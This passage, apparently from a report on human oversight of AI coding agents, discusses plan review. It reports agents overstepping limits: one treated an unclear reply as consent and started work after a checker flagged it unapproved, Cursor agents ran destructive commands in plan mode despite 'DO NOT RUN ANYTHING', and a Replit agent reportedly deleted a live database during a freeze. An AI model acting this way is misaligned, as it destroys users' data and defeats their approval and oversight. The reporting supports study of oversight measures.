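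In one project to revise a technical book, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors gave an unclear reply about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A second agent, assigned to check the list, reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the first agent edited them and started the work without asking the authors. The authors later had it undo the replacement.

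This was not typical of the projects. The agent that was supposed to compare changed files with the approved tasks flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six of those came from a file-syncing program and three followed requests or permission from the authors. But the agent did not flag some other changes, and it was also directing the work. Abdo and Brom had no comparison without approvals, so they can't say whether the approvals kept the agent within bounds.

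Automated checks also have difficulty interpreting consent. In Anthropic's tests with real cases of overeager behaviour, its check missed 17% of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

In some of the better-known incidents, an agent acted before the user had approved anything. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a plan mode in which the agent is not supposed to change files. In a forum thread titled *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a user reported that the agent acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran destructive commands. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* dates the case to December 2025 and puts the loss at about 70 files. A Cursor employee called it a critical bug but still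 asked for the records needed to investigate it.

Another user reported in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* that Cursor carried out a half-finished plan without approval. According to a similar complaint, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, the software reported that it had rejected a switch out of plan mode, then told the agent that the switch had happened. If that is right, the agent may have treated the switch as permission to proceed. Cursor staff replied that they were already tracking this class of bug. A user of Google's Antigravity reported in *Planning-Mode outbreak* that the agent twice started carrying out a plan the user was still refining.

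These are mostly users' own accounts and don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a plan mode can't be more reliable than the software that runs it.

In a frequently cited incident from July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent violated a standing instruction, but the report doesn't describe a plan that anyone had approved.

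### Misunderstandings that a plan can expose

Plan review is most useful when an agent has misunderstood a request and would do something hard to undo. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan with the step "delete old branches from the server" would have given the user a chance to object before the agent ran the command.

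In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A plan would probably not have helped, because before the search the agent could only have written "find the user's job and cancel it", which is what the user wanted. The user would have had to check which job the agent had chosen before it tried to delete it.

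Developers also have practical reasons to review plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers plan with their agents partly to prevent mistakes, and that they have difficulty reviewing the agents' finished code. Some treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) recommends reviewing the plan when a request is vague, before the agent does a lot of work and uses many tokens. Another finds code much easier to review after telling the agent exactly how to build it.

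Results from the currency task also support reviewing the plan first. Participants who could correct the agent's actions but not its plan never got both transactions done, because the missing step could only be added at the planning stage. Few of those who could edit the plan found the flaw, so that group succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time.

Reviewers can catch more when a plan is specific. If the plan for `mean` contained the step "return 0 for an empty list" instead of "handle the empty list", a reviewer who wanted an error message could correct it in a few words.
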